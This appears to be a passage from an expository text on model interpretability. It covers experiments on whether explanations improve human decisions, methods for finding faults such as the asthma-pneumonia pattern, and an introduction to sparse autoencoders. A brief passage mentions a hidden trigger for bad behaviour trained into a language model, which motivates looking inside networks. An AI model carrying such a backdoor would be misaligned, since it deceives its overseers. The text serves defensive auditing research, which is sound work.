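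## Whether people decide better with interpretable models

A loan officer may know that Model C is right 83% of the time and trust it exactly that much. But when she decides on an applicant, she can't tell from that figure whether the model's prediction is wrong.

*Decision quality* is how good a person's decisions are with a model's help, compared with those of the person alone and the model alone. Researchers who compare only with the person alone will conclude that almost any accurate model helps, even if people using the model make worse decisions than the model would alone.

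The officer can go wrong by following a wrong prediction or by overriding a right one. For yes-or-no decisions, the joint result is simple arithmetic:

correct decisions together = model's correct predictions + wrong predictions overridden − right predictions overridden

Suppose Model C gets 83 of 100 applicants right and the officer overrides 15 of its predictions. If 9 of those 15 were wrong, the final decisions are right for 83 + 9 − 6 = 86 applicants. If only 5 were wrong, the number falls to 83 + 5 − 10 = 78, and the lender would have done better without her. She improves on the model only if more than half of her overrides are of wrong predictions, which is hard because only 17 of the 100 predictions are wrong. An explanation could help her by making those 17 easier to spot. If it only persuades her to override less often, the number moves towards 83, which the lender could get by using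 the model alone.

### Identical predictions, different presentations

If officers decided better with Model C than with Model A, the lender couldn't tell how much of the difference came from Model C's extra five points of accuracy and how much from the way officers used each model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) avoided this problem by giving all participants the same predictions and varying only how the model looked. Shen's example of people failing to correct interpretable models comes from this study.

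The researchers ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with help from a linear regression. One version of the model used two features:

predicted price = $350,000 × (bathrooms) + $1,000 × (square feet) − $260,000

The other version kept these numbers and added weights for six more features, such as the number of bedrooms and the distance from the subway. For each version, some participants saw the weights and others saw a black box that gave only the prediction, which made four conditions. Everyone could see all eight facts about each apartment, even if their model used only two.

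The two versions were almost equally accurate. For the ordinary apartments, the researchers chose only those for which both versions gave the same prediction, rounded to the nearest $100,000. If people in one condition made better estimates than people in another, the model's accuracy could not be the reason.

| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Did people who saw the weights correct bad predictions less? |
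|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Real New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated prices before they met the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people got a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning, no significant difference with it |

In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and learned the sale price of each. For each of twelve test apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. About 250 people did the task without a model.

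People who saw the two-feature model's weights were the best at guessing its predictions, as the researchers had expected, so the combination of few features and visible weights passed the validity test. But people who saw eight weights did worse than everyone else, including people who saw no weights, so showing a model's weights doesn't necessarily make its predictions easier to guess. The researchers noticed this result only after the fact, though it happened again in the second experiment.

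Better understanding did not lead to better estimates. On ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than the participants, so staying closer to its predictions would have improved their estimates. In both experiments, people who saw the two weights stayed no closer than people with the eight-feature black box. They reported a quarter of a point more confidence in the model on a five-point scale, but this difference was not significant in the second experiment.

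All four groups did better than people without a model and worse than the model alone. A table compiled in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gives the average error in this task as $331,000 for people alone, $232,000 for people with the model and $200,000 for the model alone.

### Why visible weights got in the way

The last two test apartments had one bedroom and too many bathrooms. The model overvalued them because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. One was a real apartment with two bathrooms and 750 square feet, which had sold for $649,000. The two-feature model predicted $1,190,000. The other was an invented apartment with three bathrooms and 726 square feet, for which the model predicted $1,516,000.

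For the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw the model's weights stayed closer to its inflated prediction than people with a black box did. For the two-bathroom apartment, the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved from the prediction, but those who saw the weights estimated the price less accurately. People with no model did better on that apartment than people with one.

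One might expect the opposite, since anyone who can read "$350,000 per bathroom" has what she needs to see that the model will go wrong on a small apartment with three bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why participants missed this. One is information overload, in which people busy with the weights never notice that the apartment is odd. The other is *anchoring*, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have recently seen. While participants estimated the price, their own guess of the model's prediction was still on the screen. People who saw the two weights had guessed the prediction accurately, which meant guessing high. People with a black box apparently assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed lower, and having that lower number on the screen may have helped them estimate the price.

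In the third experiment, people estimated all twelve prices before they heard about the model, then saw its predictions and revised their estimates. The gap in correcting mistakes disappeared. Participants had now looked at each apartment without any weights to distract them, and the number on the screen was their own first estimate, so either conjecture could explain the change. Weight of advice, which measures how far people move towards a prediction, did not differ significantly between the two-feature model with visible weights and the eight-feature black box. It also made no difference whether the researchers attributed the black box's predictions to a model or to a human expert.

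The fourth experiment dropped the guessing task and used only the two-feature model. It included the three-bathroom apartment again, along with an even stranger one with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 350 square feet. The gap between visible weights and a black box reappeared, so anchoring on the guess can't be the whole explanation. Half of the participants also got a message in red saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and asking them to take this into account. The message made people correct the model more, and among those who got it there was no significant difference between visible weights and a black box.

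That fits the overload conjecture but doesn't prove it. The message showed people exactly where to look, which would help anyone who had missed the extra bathrooms, whatever the reason. The result also bears on the necessity test, because a warning about unusual cases works without anyone reading the model, so the lender could add one to Model C. The lender would have a harder task than the researchers, who knew in advance which apartments were odd. They suggest training a second model to detect such cases.

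Seeing the weights did help the researchers. They chose their unusual apartments by looking at the model's formula and noticing how much a bathroom added to the predicted price, and they say this would have been harder with a black box. But they were looking for a weakness and had no time limit, while the participants were trying to price an apartment.

The experiments covered a single linear model, one kind of decision and lay participants. People with the two-feature version may also have thought it crude, since they could see six facts it left out and nobody told them that using those facts would hardly improve it. And because the design holds accuracy fixed, the lender can't use the results to decide whether to replace Model C with Model A. The experiments do show that a formal measure can pass the validity test and still fail on relevance, since the two-feature model with visible weights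 was the easiest to anticipate but gave people no advantage in estimating prices.

### Explanations added to a black box

A post-hoc explanation might help people notice when a complicated model is wrong. Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021) tested this with 300 people in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* Half judged from census records whether a person had a high income, and half judged whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years. For each task, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw a model's prediction, and 50 saw a prediction with an explanation. Each explanation was a short rule listing facts about the person that determined the model's output regardless of the other facts.

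On the income task, people were more accurate with the model's predictions than alone, and adding explanations made no statistically significant difference. On the reoffending task, the three groups did not differ reliably, perhaps because the model was right only about 69% of the time and people working alone were right 64% of the time. Participants followed correct predictions more often than incorrect ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart, but there was no evidence that explanations improved it. Of the 200 people who had a model's help, only 14 did better than the model, ten without explanations and four with them. These numbers are too small to show that explanations did harm, and with 50 people in a group the researchers could have missed a small benefit. But without the group that saw only predictions, they might have credited explanations with the improvement on the income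 task.

Bansal and colleagues listed eight studies in which explanations had helped people do better than they did alone, on tasks from spotting fake hotel reviews to predicting loan defaults. In all eight, the model alone would have done better still. When a model is much more accurate than its users, any explanation that persuades them to follow it will improve their results, so better results don't show whether they have learned to catch its mistakes.

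So Bansal and colleagues looked for tasks where people and models were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from an American law school entrance test. The models were right 84% of the time on the reviews and 65% on the logic questions, close to people's scores in pilot studies. Participants earned bonuses for accuracy, and on the reviews nobody could earn the largest ones by copying the model.

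The comparison group saw the model's answer and its confidence in that answer. Other groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, this highlighted the words that had influenced the model most, and for logic questions it was a short written argument. The beer reviews show the typical result:

| Who decided | Accuracy on beer reviews |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| Model alone | 84% |
| People with the model's answer and confidence | 89% |
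| People who also saw highlighted words | 88% |

People working with the model outperformed either alone on all three tasks, but explanations did not add a significant improvement on any of them. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the model's preferred answer led people to override fewer of its predictions, both right and wrong. This made them more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On book reviews, however, the highlights seemed to help people when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people found the model's mistakes on those reviews obvious and learned to rely on it less.

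The quality of the explanations doesn't seem to have been the main problem, because on the reviews, replacing the computer's highlights with phrases a researcher had chosen made no significant difference. The researchers also highlighted evidence for the opposite answer whenever the model was unsure. As intended, people then agreed less often with its uncertain answers, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. Doubting the model could help only if they also knew the right answer themselves.

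Confidence scores are another alternative for the necessity test. They helped people decide when to follow the model, although they don't show how it works.

### The evidence from 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. Many had several conditions, which gave 370 comparisons. The results are given as Hedges' *g*, roughly a difference in standard deviations.

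| Comparison | Average effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Together, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| Together, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

On average, people did better with AI than alone, but not as well as the better of the two would have done alone. One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe used the same procedure for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to rely on it. If so, officers who would do fairly well without a model are the most likely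 to gain from supervising one.

Neither explanations from the AI system nor displays of its confidence made a significant difference to the joint result. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers put less effort into these features and more into dividing the work between people and AI. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after getting the AI's input. Only three experiments gave the AI and the person separate parts of the task in advance.

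This result averages over many kinds of explanations and settings, and the effects varied enormously between experiments. Explanations could therefore help in some situations and do harm in others even though the average is near zero. Vaccaro and colleagues say they had too few studies to test whether the effect depends on factors such as the type of AI. The analysis also covers explanations of AI systems in general, so it doesn't directly compare simple models with complicated ones.

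### What an explanation is worth for a stated decision

Accuracy treats all mistakes as equally bad, but a lender may lose far more from a default than from turning away a good customer. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose valuing an explanation by how much it improves a particular decision. Somebody first has to specify the possible actions, the unknown fact that matters (such as whether the applicant will repay), and a payoff for every combination. Then

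value of the explanation = average payoff with the explanation − average payoff without it

In both cases, the decision-makers see the applicant's record and the model's prediction. The value is negative if the explanation makes their decisions worse.

Guo and colleagues also calculate how much decisions could improve, because a gain of $30 per applicant might be nearly all that an explanation could achieve or only a tiny fraction of it. Their benchmark is an ideal decision-maker who knows exactly how often people with each kind of record repay and always picks the action with the best average payoff.

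For example, suppose a lender gains $1,000 from a loan that the borrower repays, loses $3,000 from a default, and gets nothing from a refusal. Of 100 applicants, 70 have clean records, and 65 of those would repay. The other 30 have blemished records, and 15 of them would repay. Approving everyone would bring in 80 × $1,000 − 20 × $3,000 = $20,000, or $200 per applicant. The ideal decision-maker would approve only the applicants with clean records, because the others lose money on average, and would make 65 × $1,000 − 5 × $3,000 = $50,000, or $500 per applicant. Suppose real officers average $350 per applicant with the model's predictions and $380 when they also see explanations.

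| Quantity | Calculation | Per applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Most that anyone could gain from using the records | $500 − $200 | $300 |
| Room left by the officers' present decisions | $500 − $350 | $150 |
| Value of the explanation | $380 − $350 | $30 |

The explanation made up a fifth of the officers' shortfall. If they had already been averaging $495, the lender could have known without an experiment that explanations were not worth providing.

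Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation doesn't help an ideal decision-maker. A method like LIME or SHAP computes its explanation from the applicant's record and the model's prediction, so the explanation can't contain any information about the applicant that they don't. It can help only people who don't get everything useful out of the record by themselves. That includes all real loan officers, so explanations can still be useful, but their benefit depends on human limitations, which nobody can measure by inspecting the explanation. The proof also assumes that the decision-maker sees everything the model sees. An officer who has only a summary of the record might learn new facts from an explanation.

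Guo and colleagues reanalysed Bansal and colleagues' review experiments and found that most of the explanations held almost no information about the right answer beyond what people's own decisions already reflected. They argue that researchers could have predicted the disappointing result. People were poor at spotting fake hotel reviews, so that task left more room for improvement. In an experiment by Lai and Tan (2019), highlighting the words that influenced the model's prediction raised people's accuracy on this task by 10 percentage points. But highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the margins of error overlap. Much of the benefit may therefore have had nothing to do with understanding the model.

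This way of valuing explanations fits a purpose-first view of interpretability well, because the payoffs reflect the purpose. Its main practical difficulty is that it requires knowing outcomes. In the example, refusing an applicant pays nothing whether or not she would have repaid, so the lender can calculate the officers' averages from the approved loans. To calculate the ideal result, it would also have to know whether refused applicants would have repaid, which it never observes. If the payoffs counted the loss to a good borrower who is turned away, the lender would have to guess even to calculate the value of the explanation.

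### Professionals, practice and feedback

Most participants in these experiments were lay people who spent less than half an hour on an unfamiliar task. A loan officer who uses the same model for years might gradually learn what its explanations look like when it is about to make a mistake, and a short experiment would not show this.

Some evidence suggests that professionals can benefit from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions using an AI system's predictions, both with and without explanations. Their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of melanomas they caught and the share of harmless lesions they cleared, was 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations. The improvement was statistically significant but uneven. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20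 did worse and 22 stayed the same.

Other professionals gained less. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of such studies, describes 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without help, 87.7% with an AI system's predictions, and 88.5% when the system also highlighted the parts of the scan that had influenced it. The gain from predictions was statistically significant, but the further gain from highlighting was not. With 35 surgeons, the study doesn't rule out a benefit from highlighting as large as the dermatologists' 2.8 points.

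Language models make these comparisons harder to interpret because they can argue for their answers. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment in which 101 radiologists diagnosed patients with help from GPT-4. Depending on their group, they saw a single diagnosis, a ranked list of the five most likely diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists can check this reasoning against the patient's images and learn from it even if GPT-4 reached its answer in some other way. If the reasoning improves their diagnoses, it may be because it contains useful medical information, not because they understand the model better.

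Some evidence supports the argument about practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' results. When participants got explanations and learned how their cases turned out, people and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone. They tended to do worse when participants got explanations without that feedback. This makes sense, because people who never learn the outcomes can't discover which explanations accompany mistakes.

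However, studies that give feedback may differ from other studies in many ways, and experiments that vary feedback directly are still needed, according to the reanalysis. A lack of feedback also can't explain the results above. Alufaisan and colleagues told participants after each of 50 decisions whether they had been right, and Bansal and colleagues did the same in their review tasks, but explanations brought no significant improvement in either study. A loan officer makes far more than 50 decisions in a career, but these results do show that feedback doesn't quickly make explanations improve people's decisions.

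People can learn a simple model quickly. In a pilot for their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked participants to estimate each apartment's price just before showing them the model's prediction. Participants who could see the model's two weights gave first estimates closer to the prediction than other participants did, probably because they had learned the model's prices for a bathroom and a square foot from earlier apartments. A formula that can be memorized is a real advantage for a field worker without a computer. But participants who learn the model this way also learn its errors, such as the one about bathrooms, and they need to know what the apartments sold for to learn when to override it.

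A loan officer gets that kind of feedback slowly, and never for the applicants she refuses. After long experience with Model B, she would be very good at predicting its scores but would have learned much less about which of its refusals to overturn.

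## Finding faults in predictive models

A loan officer has to judge each applicant quickly, while an auditor who checks the model before the lender uses it has more time and looks for patterns that would do harm. The safety argument for readable models concerns the auditor's task. If a harmful pattern holds throughout the available records, the model's accuracy can look fine, but a person who reads the model may still recognise the pattern. In the slides for a talk, Caruana (2017) imagined a model trained on a million patients, with excellent results on test data, and said it was not safe to use until a human expert could understand and edit it.

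### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example, a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks, but the project also tried a method that learned if-then rules. One of its rules was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients.

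Because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The treatment there worked so well that they died less often than average.

Testing the model on held-out patients could not reveal the problem. Suppose, for illustration, that 11% of all patients die, but only 5% of asthmatics do, because they get intensive care. Without it, 25% of them would die. A model that predicts 5% for asthmatics is right about both the training patients and the held-out patients, because both groups went through the same hospitals and got the same care. Changing the prediction to 25% would make the model score worse on the test. The prediction becomes dangerous only when a hospital acts on it and sends asthmatics home, where they don't get the intensive care that kept their death rate at 5%.

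The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthma feature, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else might need fixing. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received aggressive treatment that made them look safe. They chose logistic regression instead, where anyone could change the weight on asthma by hand.

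On one of its two datasets, this choice substantially reduced predictive performance. The network had an AUC of 0.86, and logistic regression had 0.77. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is guessing.) On the other dataset, the gap was about 0.02.

Caruana and colleagues later fitted a generalized additive model with ten pairwise interactions to the second dataset, which covers 14,199 patients. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly better than a random forest's 0.846. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The original project also had readable models, but it had not recognised the last two as problems. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause as for asthma but had not confirmed it.

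Reading the model also exposed a gap in the heart-rate data. The curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because no patient had a recorded rate in that range. The hospitals had apparently treated such rates as normal and entered them as zero.

Reading the model could not reveal the correct weight for asthma. The records contained too little about asthmatics who went without intensive care, so whoever repaired the model had to set the weight to zero or choose a positive value by judgement.

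### What made the fault visible

Small size mattered less in finding the asthma pattern than people might expect. The additive model had 56 terms, far more than anyone can keep in mind, but a reader with patience can get through 56 graphs. Size did matter for a second model in the same paper, which predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days and had more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues examined only three patients and the six terms that added most to each one's risk, so they could easily have missed a fault like the asthma pattern.

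The additive structure helped more. It put the effect of asthma on a single graph, except for any interactions, whereas a random forest spreads it over hundreds of trees. But a tester could also get that graph from a neural network by running it on every patient twice, once with asthma marked as present and once as absent, and averaging the difference. Repeating this for all 46 features would have been little work, and it would have revealed the asthma pattern if the network had learned it. The tester could still miss a pattern confined to a small group, such as pregnant women over 40, because it would barely change the average. An additive model without interactions can't contain such a pattern.

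Finding the fault also required a feature with a medical meaning and a reader who knew some medicine. Nobody would have objected to the negative weight if the feature's name had been meaningless, or if the reader hadn't known that asthma is dangerous. Neither the feature's meaning nor the reader's knowledge affects the number of terms or the interaction strength.

### A simple rule with a hidden fault

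Suppose a lender trains a model on 1,000 past borrowers, of whom 200 defaulted, and gets a single rule: refuse anyone with two or more phone numbers on file. The rule correctly classifies 92% of past borrowers, including held-out ones. An auditor might find it plausible, since people who keep changing their number may also have unstable finances.

When they applied, 40 of the 800 borrowers who repaid and 10 of the 200 who defaulted gave two phone numbers, which is 5% of each group. The lender's debt collectors later added a second number to the files of another 150 defaulters while trying to reach them. The rule therefore catches 160 defaulters and approves 760 borrowers who repaid, so it is right 92% of the time. Collectors haven't added numbers to the files of new applicants, so the rule refuses only 50 of every 1,000, 10 of whom would have defaulted. It is right for 77% of new applicants,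 whereas approving everyone would be right for 80%.

The rule has one feature, one question and no interactions, so it is as interpretable as a model can be by every formal measure. Someone from the collections department would probably spot the fault at once, and so would someone who never saw the rule but tested it on files as they stood on the day of application.

### Do people find planted faults?

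In the pneumonia case, readers found a fault in the model, but nobody knows how many others they missed. To measure a detection rate, researchers have to plant faults themselves.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with neural networks that classify images. They added a signal to the training images of one category, such as a hospital tag on X-rays of children before puberty, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To check whether a network relied on the signal, they added it to clean images and measured how often the network switched to that category. They called a network faulty if it switched more than 85% of the time.

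They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Only some participants knew about possible false signals. The table gives median answers on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| What participants saw | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
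| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Highlighted pixels | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Importance of chosen concepts | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When participants had no warning, explanations lowered the faulty model's typical rating from 4 to 3. That may reflect some suspicion, particularly for highlighted pixels and concepts, where the sound model's typical rating stayed at 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and Adebayo and colleagues concluded that unwarned participants did not conclusively reject the faulty model with any method. Only participants who were warned and saw concept scores rejected it.

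Part of the reason is that highlighted pixels can reveal a hospital tag only if the tester looks at an image that has one, and a concept score for the tag exists only if someone thought to ask for it. In separate measurements, the highlighting methods tended to mark the tag even when the network was not relying on it, and they performed poorly on the blurred background even when the researchers knew about it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion, arguing that some post-hoc methods may be able to detect unknown false signals.

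Medical training doesn't seem to solve the problem. In an experiment described in University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, clinicians failed to notice an AI model's bad advice even when they saw an explanation of its logic. The systematically biased model lowered their diagnostic accuracy, and explanations did not significantly help, according to Healthcare Dive. One possible reason is that the same features may drive both a model's wrong predictions and its right ones, as *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* warns.

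All of this concerns explanations of models that people can't read. The evidence on readable models is mostly about whether people understand what they see. In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* (2020), twelve clinicians reviewed eight of an additive model's risk graphs and judged statements about them. They got 83% right, compared with 50% expected from guessing, and their accuracy depended on how complicated the graphs were. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) argues that current additive models' graphs for pairs of features are often too irregular for anyone to check against existing knowledge in the field.

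Readers can also see faults that aren't there. *Correcting Misinterpretations of Additive Models* shows that linear and additive models can give weight to features that carry no information about the outcome by themselves, only because they help cancel noise in other features. A related effect made the weight of −9 on bank income in the earlier lending example look like a penalty on high earners.

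Several recent projects let experts act on what they read in a model. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) introduced a tool for redrawing an additive model's curves, which physicians have begun to use on pneumonia and sepsis models. Seven data scientists tried the tool and liked it. Their suggested tasks on a loan model included looking for surprising patterns, but also making the credit score's curve rise steadily, so the exercise did not test whether they could find unknown faults. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), participants rated a transparent assistant's predictions as easier to check than a black box's, by 8.8 to 7.8. One participant praised the transparent assistant because you could rely on it to have marked everything important. This is worrying, because an auditor needs to look for what the assistant missed.

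The apartment-price experiments come closest to planting a fault in a readable model. In some cases, people who saw the model's weights were worse at correcting its mistakes than people who did not.

### Reading and testing the same model

*Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) shows what each approach adds. The project aimed to predict which children with a head injury would turn out to have a brain injury. An AI agent searched clinical notes for useful yes-or-no questions and put five of them into a linear model. Over four rounds, the team, which included a paediatric emergency doctor, read the result and changed the agent's instructions.

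The first model had an AUC of 0.92, which surprised the team. Two of its five questions accounted for the high score. One was whether the note mentioned a standard coma scale, which depends on how a doctor writes notes. The other was about bleeding in the brain, which doctors usually learn of only from a scan. The team had already tried to keep scan results out of the data, but many children had come from other hospitals with a diagnosis. Both faults raised the test score, so the score hid them, but reading the five questions exposed them.

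In the second model, a normal result on the coma scale *raised* the risk. The team therefore required the direction of every weight to match what a language model predicted on medical grounds. The third model had sensible questions and weights, and an AUC of 0.90. But the requirement also made the weights less informative to a reader, because their directions would have matched the predictions whether or not the model was sound.

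Then the team compared the two hospital campuses that had supplied the data. The AUC was 0.93 at the first and 0.71 at the second. Loss of consciousness, the most heavily weighted feature, separated the children well at the first campus, which receives more severe cases, and poorly at the second. Three quarters of the data came from the first campus, so the gap did not show in the overall score. Giving both campuses equal weight in training raised the second campus's AUC to 0.80. Nothing in the formula was medically wrong, and the team found the problem only by comparing results.

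### Other ways to find a fault

The comparison between campuses is an example of validation at other sites. Testers can also run stress tests, in which they change the inputs and see how the output changes, or monitor the model's results once it is in use. The table compares these methods with reading. An ordinary test on held-out records would miss all five faults.

| Fault | Reading the model | Testing at another site | Changing inputs on purpose | Monitoring in use |
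|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good care hides a danger (asthma) | Yes, with medical knowledge | No, if the other site gives the same care | Yes, if the tester knows how risk should change | Only after harm |
| Staff add information after the outcome (phone numbers) | Only with knowledge of how staff keep the files | Only if the other site keeps files differently | Shows reliance on the feature, not that it is a mistake | Yes, once outcomes arrive |
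| A pattern holds at one site only (loss of consciousness) | Unlikely | Yes | No | Yes, if staff track sites separately |
| An image model relies on a hospital tag | Nobody can read the network | Yes, if the tags differ | Yes, if the tester suspects the tag | Yes, if the tags change |
| The live system supplies income in dollars, not $10,000s | No | No | No | Yes, almost at once |

Reading the model is hardest to replace in the asthma case. Data from other hospitals would confirm the false pattern if they all sent asthmatics to intensive care. A trial that withheld this care would expose it, but Caruana and colleagues point out that changing patients' care to get better data is usually unethical. Comparing the model's predictions with asthma switched on and off would also reveal the pattern, but the tester would need the same medical knowledge as a reader to see that it was false. For known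 features, a readable model therefore mainly saves effort.

Testing at other sites, by contrast, can reveal a fault that nobody suspects. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* describes a study by Zech and colleagues of neural networks that detect pneumonia, which used 158,323 X-rays from three institutions. The networks got good results partly by relying on false signals. Comparing hospitals can reveal such signals, since a signal from one hospital may be missing at another. Testers still have to work out what the signal was. An explanation may help them do so, as Adebayo and colleagues found for visible signals that people already suspect.

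Monitoring is the only one of these methods that covers the whole system as people use it. *Artificial intelligence for perioperative precision in surgical oncology* recommends audit logs and incident reviews because errors can come from the model, its installation in a hospital, or the clinicians who use it. If the lender's website sent Model B an income of 40,000 when it expected 4, the applicant would get 120,000 points for it, but the formula would still look sensible. Monitoring is weak where outcomes come late or never, as with refused applicants, and it can't prevent the first injuries.

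### Do simpler models hold up better?

There are reasons to expect simple models to keep working when conditions change, which would leave auditors less to find. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, considers deep neural networks particularly vulnerable to such changes because they have so many inputs. Fewer inputs also leave less room for clerical error. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, notes that COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, needs more than 130 facts about a person. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain at least one error, compared with about 4% for a model with four features, like Model B.

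The evidence above also includes counterexamples. The rule learner, the logistic regression and the additive model all learned that asthma is protective. The head-injury model used only five questions and still did much worse at one campus. Most examples of neural networks failing at new hospitals involve images, so they don't show whether a small model does better than a large one on ordinary records.

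Having few features can even make a model more fragile. If credit bureaus began to count phone contracts as credit history, many applicants' histories would immediately grow by several years. Model A uses no other feature, so it would start approving people it used to refuse. Model B would give them two more points for each added year. Nobody could guess the effect on Model C from its size, but the lender could measure it by adding years to old records and rerunning all three models. The lender could also train each model on older loans and test it on more recent ones, which takes about the same effort whether or not anyone can read the model.

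## Interpreting large neural networks for safety

The lender can alter each of a model's four features and watch the output. But testers of a language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, can try only a tiny fraction of the texts that people might give it. Even extensive testing could miss a fault that appears only after an unusual phrase, so some safety researchers want to look inside the network.

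Safety researchers learn very little from a model's size and type. Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, has more than two billion adjustable values, and halving that number would make it no easier to follow, as with Model C's trees. Nearly all current language models are transformers, so type hardly distinguishes them. And if somebody trained a hidden trigger for bad behaviour into a safe model, its size and type would stay the same.

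Since a language model doesn't come in readable parts, researchers try to extract some. The best-known tool for this is the *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a short list of features. The formal measures now describe those features, not the model's size or type. ("Feature" here means something the network represents internally, not a fact about a loan applicant.)

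### From activations to features

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents a token by a list of numbers called *activations*. In Gemma 2 2B, the list has 2,304 numbers. A single number often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to interpret. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual explanation, which is that the network represents more concepts than there are numbers in the list. On this account, each concept has its own *direction*, a fixed pattern across the whole list, and the activations are a sum of the few patterns that apply at the moment.

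Suppose a tiny network has two activations, x₁ and x₂, and represents three concepts. Text about law gives (5, 0), text in French gives (0, 5), and text about cooking gives (3, 4). Because x₁ is positive for both law and cooking, a positive x₁ alone is not enough to identify the topic.

Researchers run the network on a large amount of text and record the activations. The autoencoder then *encodes* each list, which means that it calculates one value per feature from a weighted sum and replaces any negative result with zero. After successful training, the three features might be:

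law = max(0, x₁ − 0.8x₂)

French = max(0, x₂ − 1.5x₁)

cooking = max(0, 2.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ − 12.5)

A token with activations (3.1, 3.9) gets 0 for law, 0 for French and 5 for cooking. Next, the autoencoder *decodes* these values by multiplying each one by its feature's direction and adding the results:

reconstruction = law × (1, 0) + French × (0, 1) + cooking × (0.6, 0.8)

This gives (3, 4), which is close to the original. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss as small as possible, on average:

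loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × (sum of the feature values)

The squared error is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.02 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.52. The autoencoder could have reconstructed the token perfectly with 3.1 of law and 3.9 of French, but the loss would have been 0.1 × 7 = 0.70, so training favours the single cooking feature. If λ were only 0.005, the losses would be 0.045 and 0.035, and training would favour the mixture of law and French, which gives the wrong topic. The formula doesn't measure whether features are meaningful, so researchers can only hope that a short, accurate list of features will also be a meaningful one.

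Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on one of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers. Between 80 and 320 of those features were active for a typical token. Somebody could read through 80 features for a single token, but auditing that one layer would mean reading all 73,728. As with decision trees, an explanation of one case can therefore be much shorter than an explanation of the whole.

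### Scoring the features

The simplest measure is the average number of active features per token, which researchers call L0. Fewer active features mean a shorter description.

Researchers measure reconstruction quality in two ways. *Explained variance* is 1 minus the squared reconstruction error divided by the total variation in the activations, so 1 is perfect. *Loss recovered* depends on how well the language model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces its own activations:

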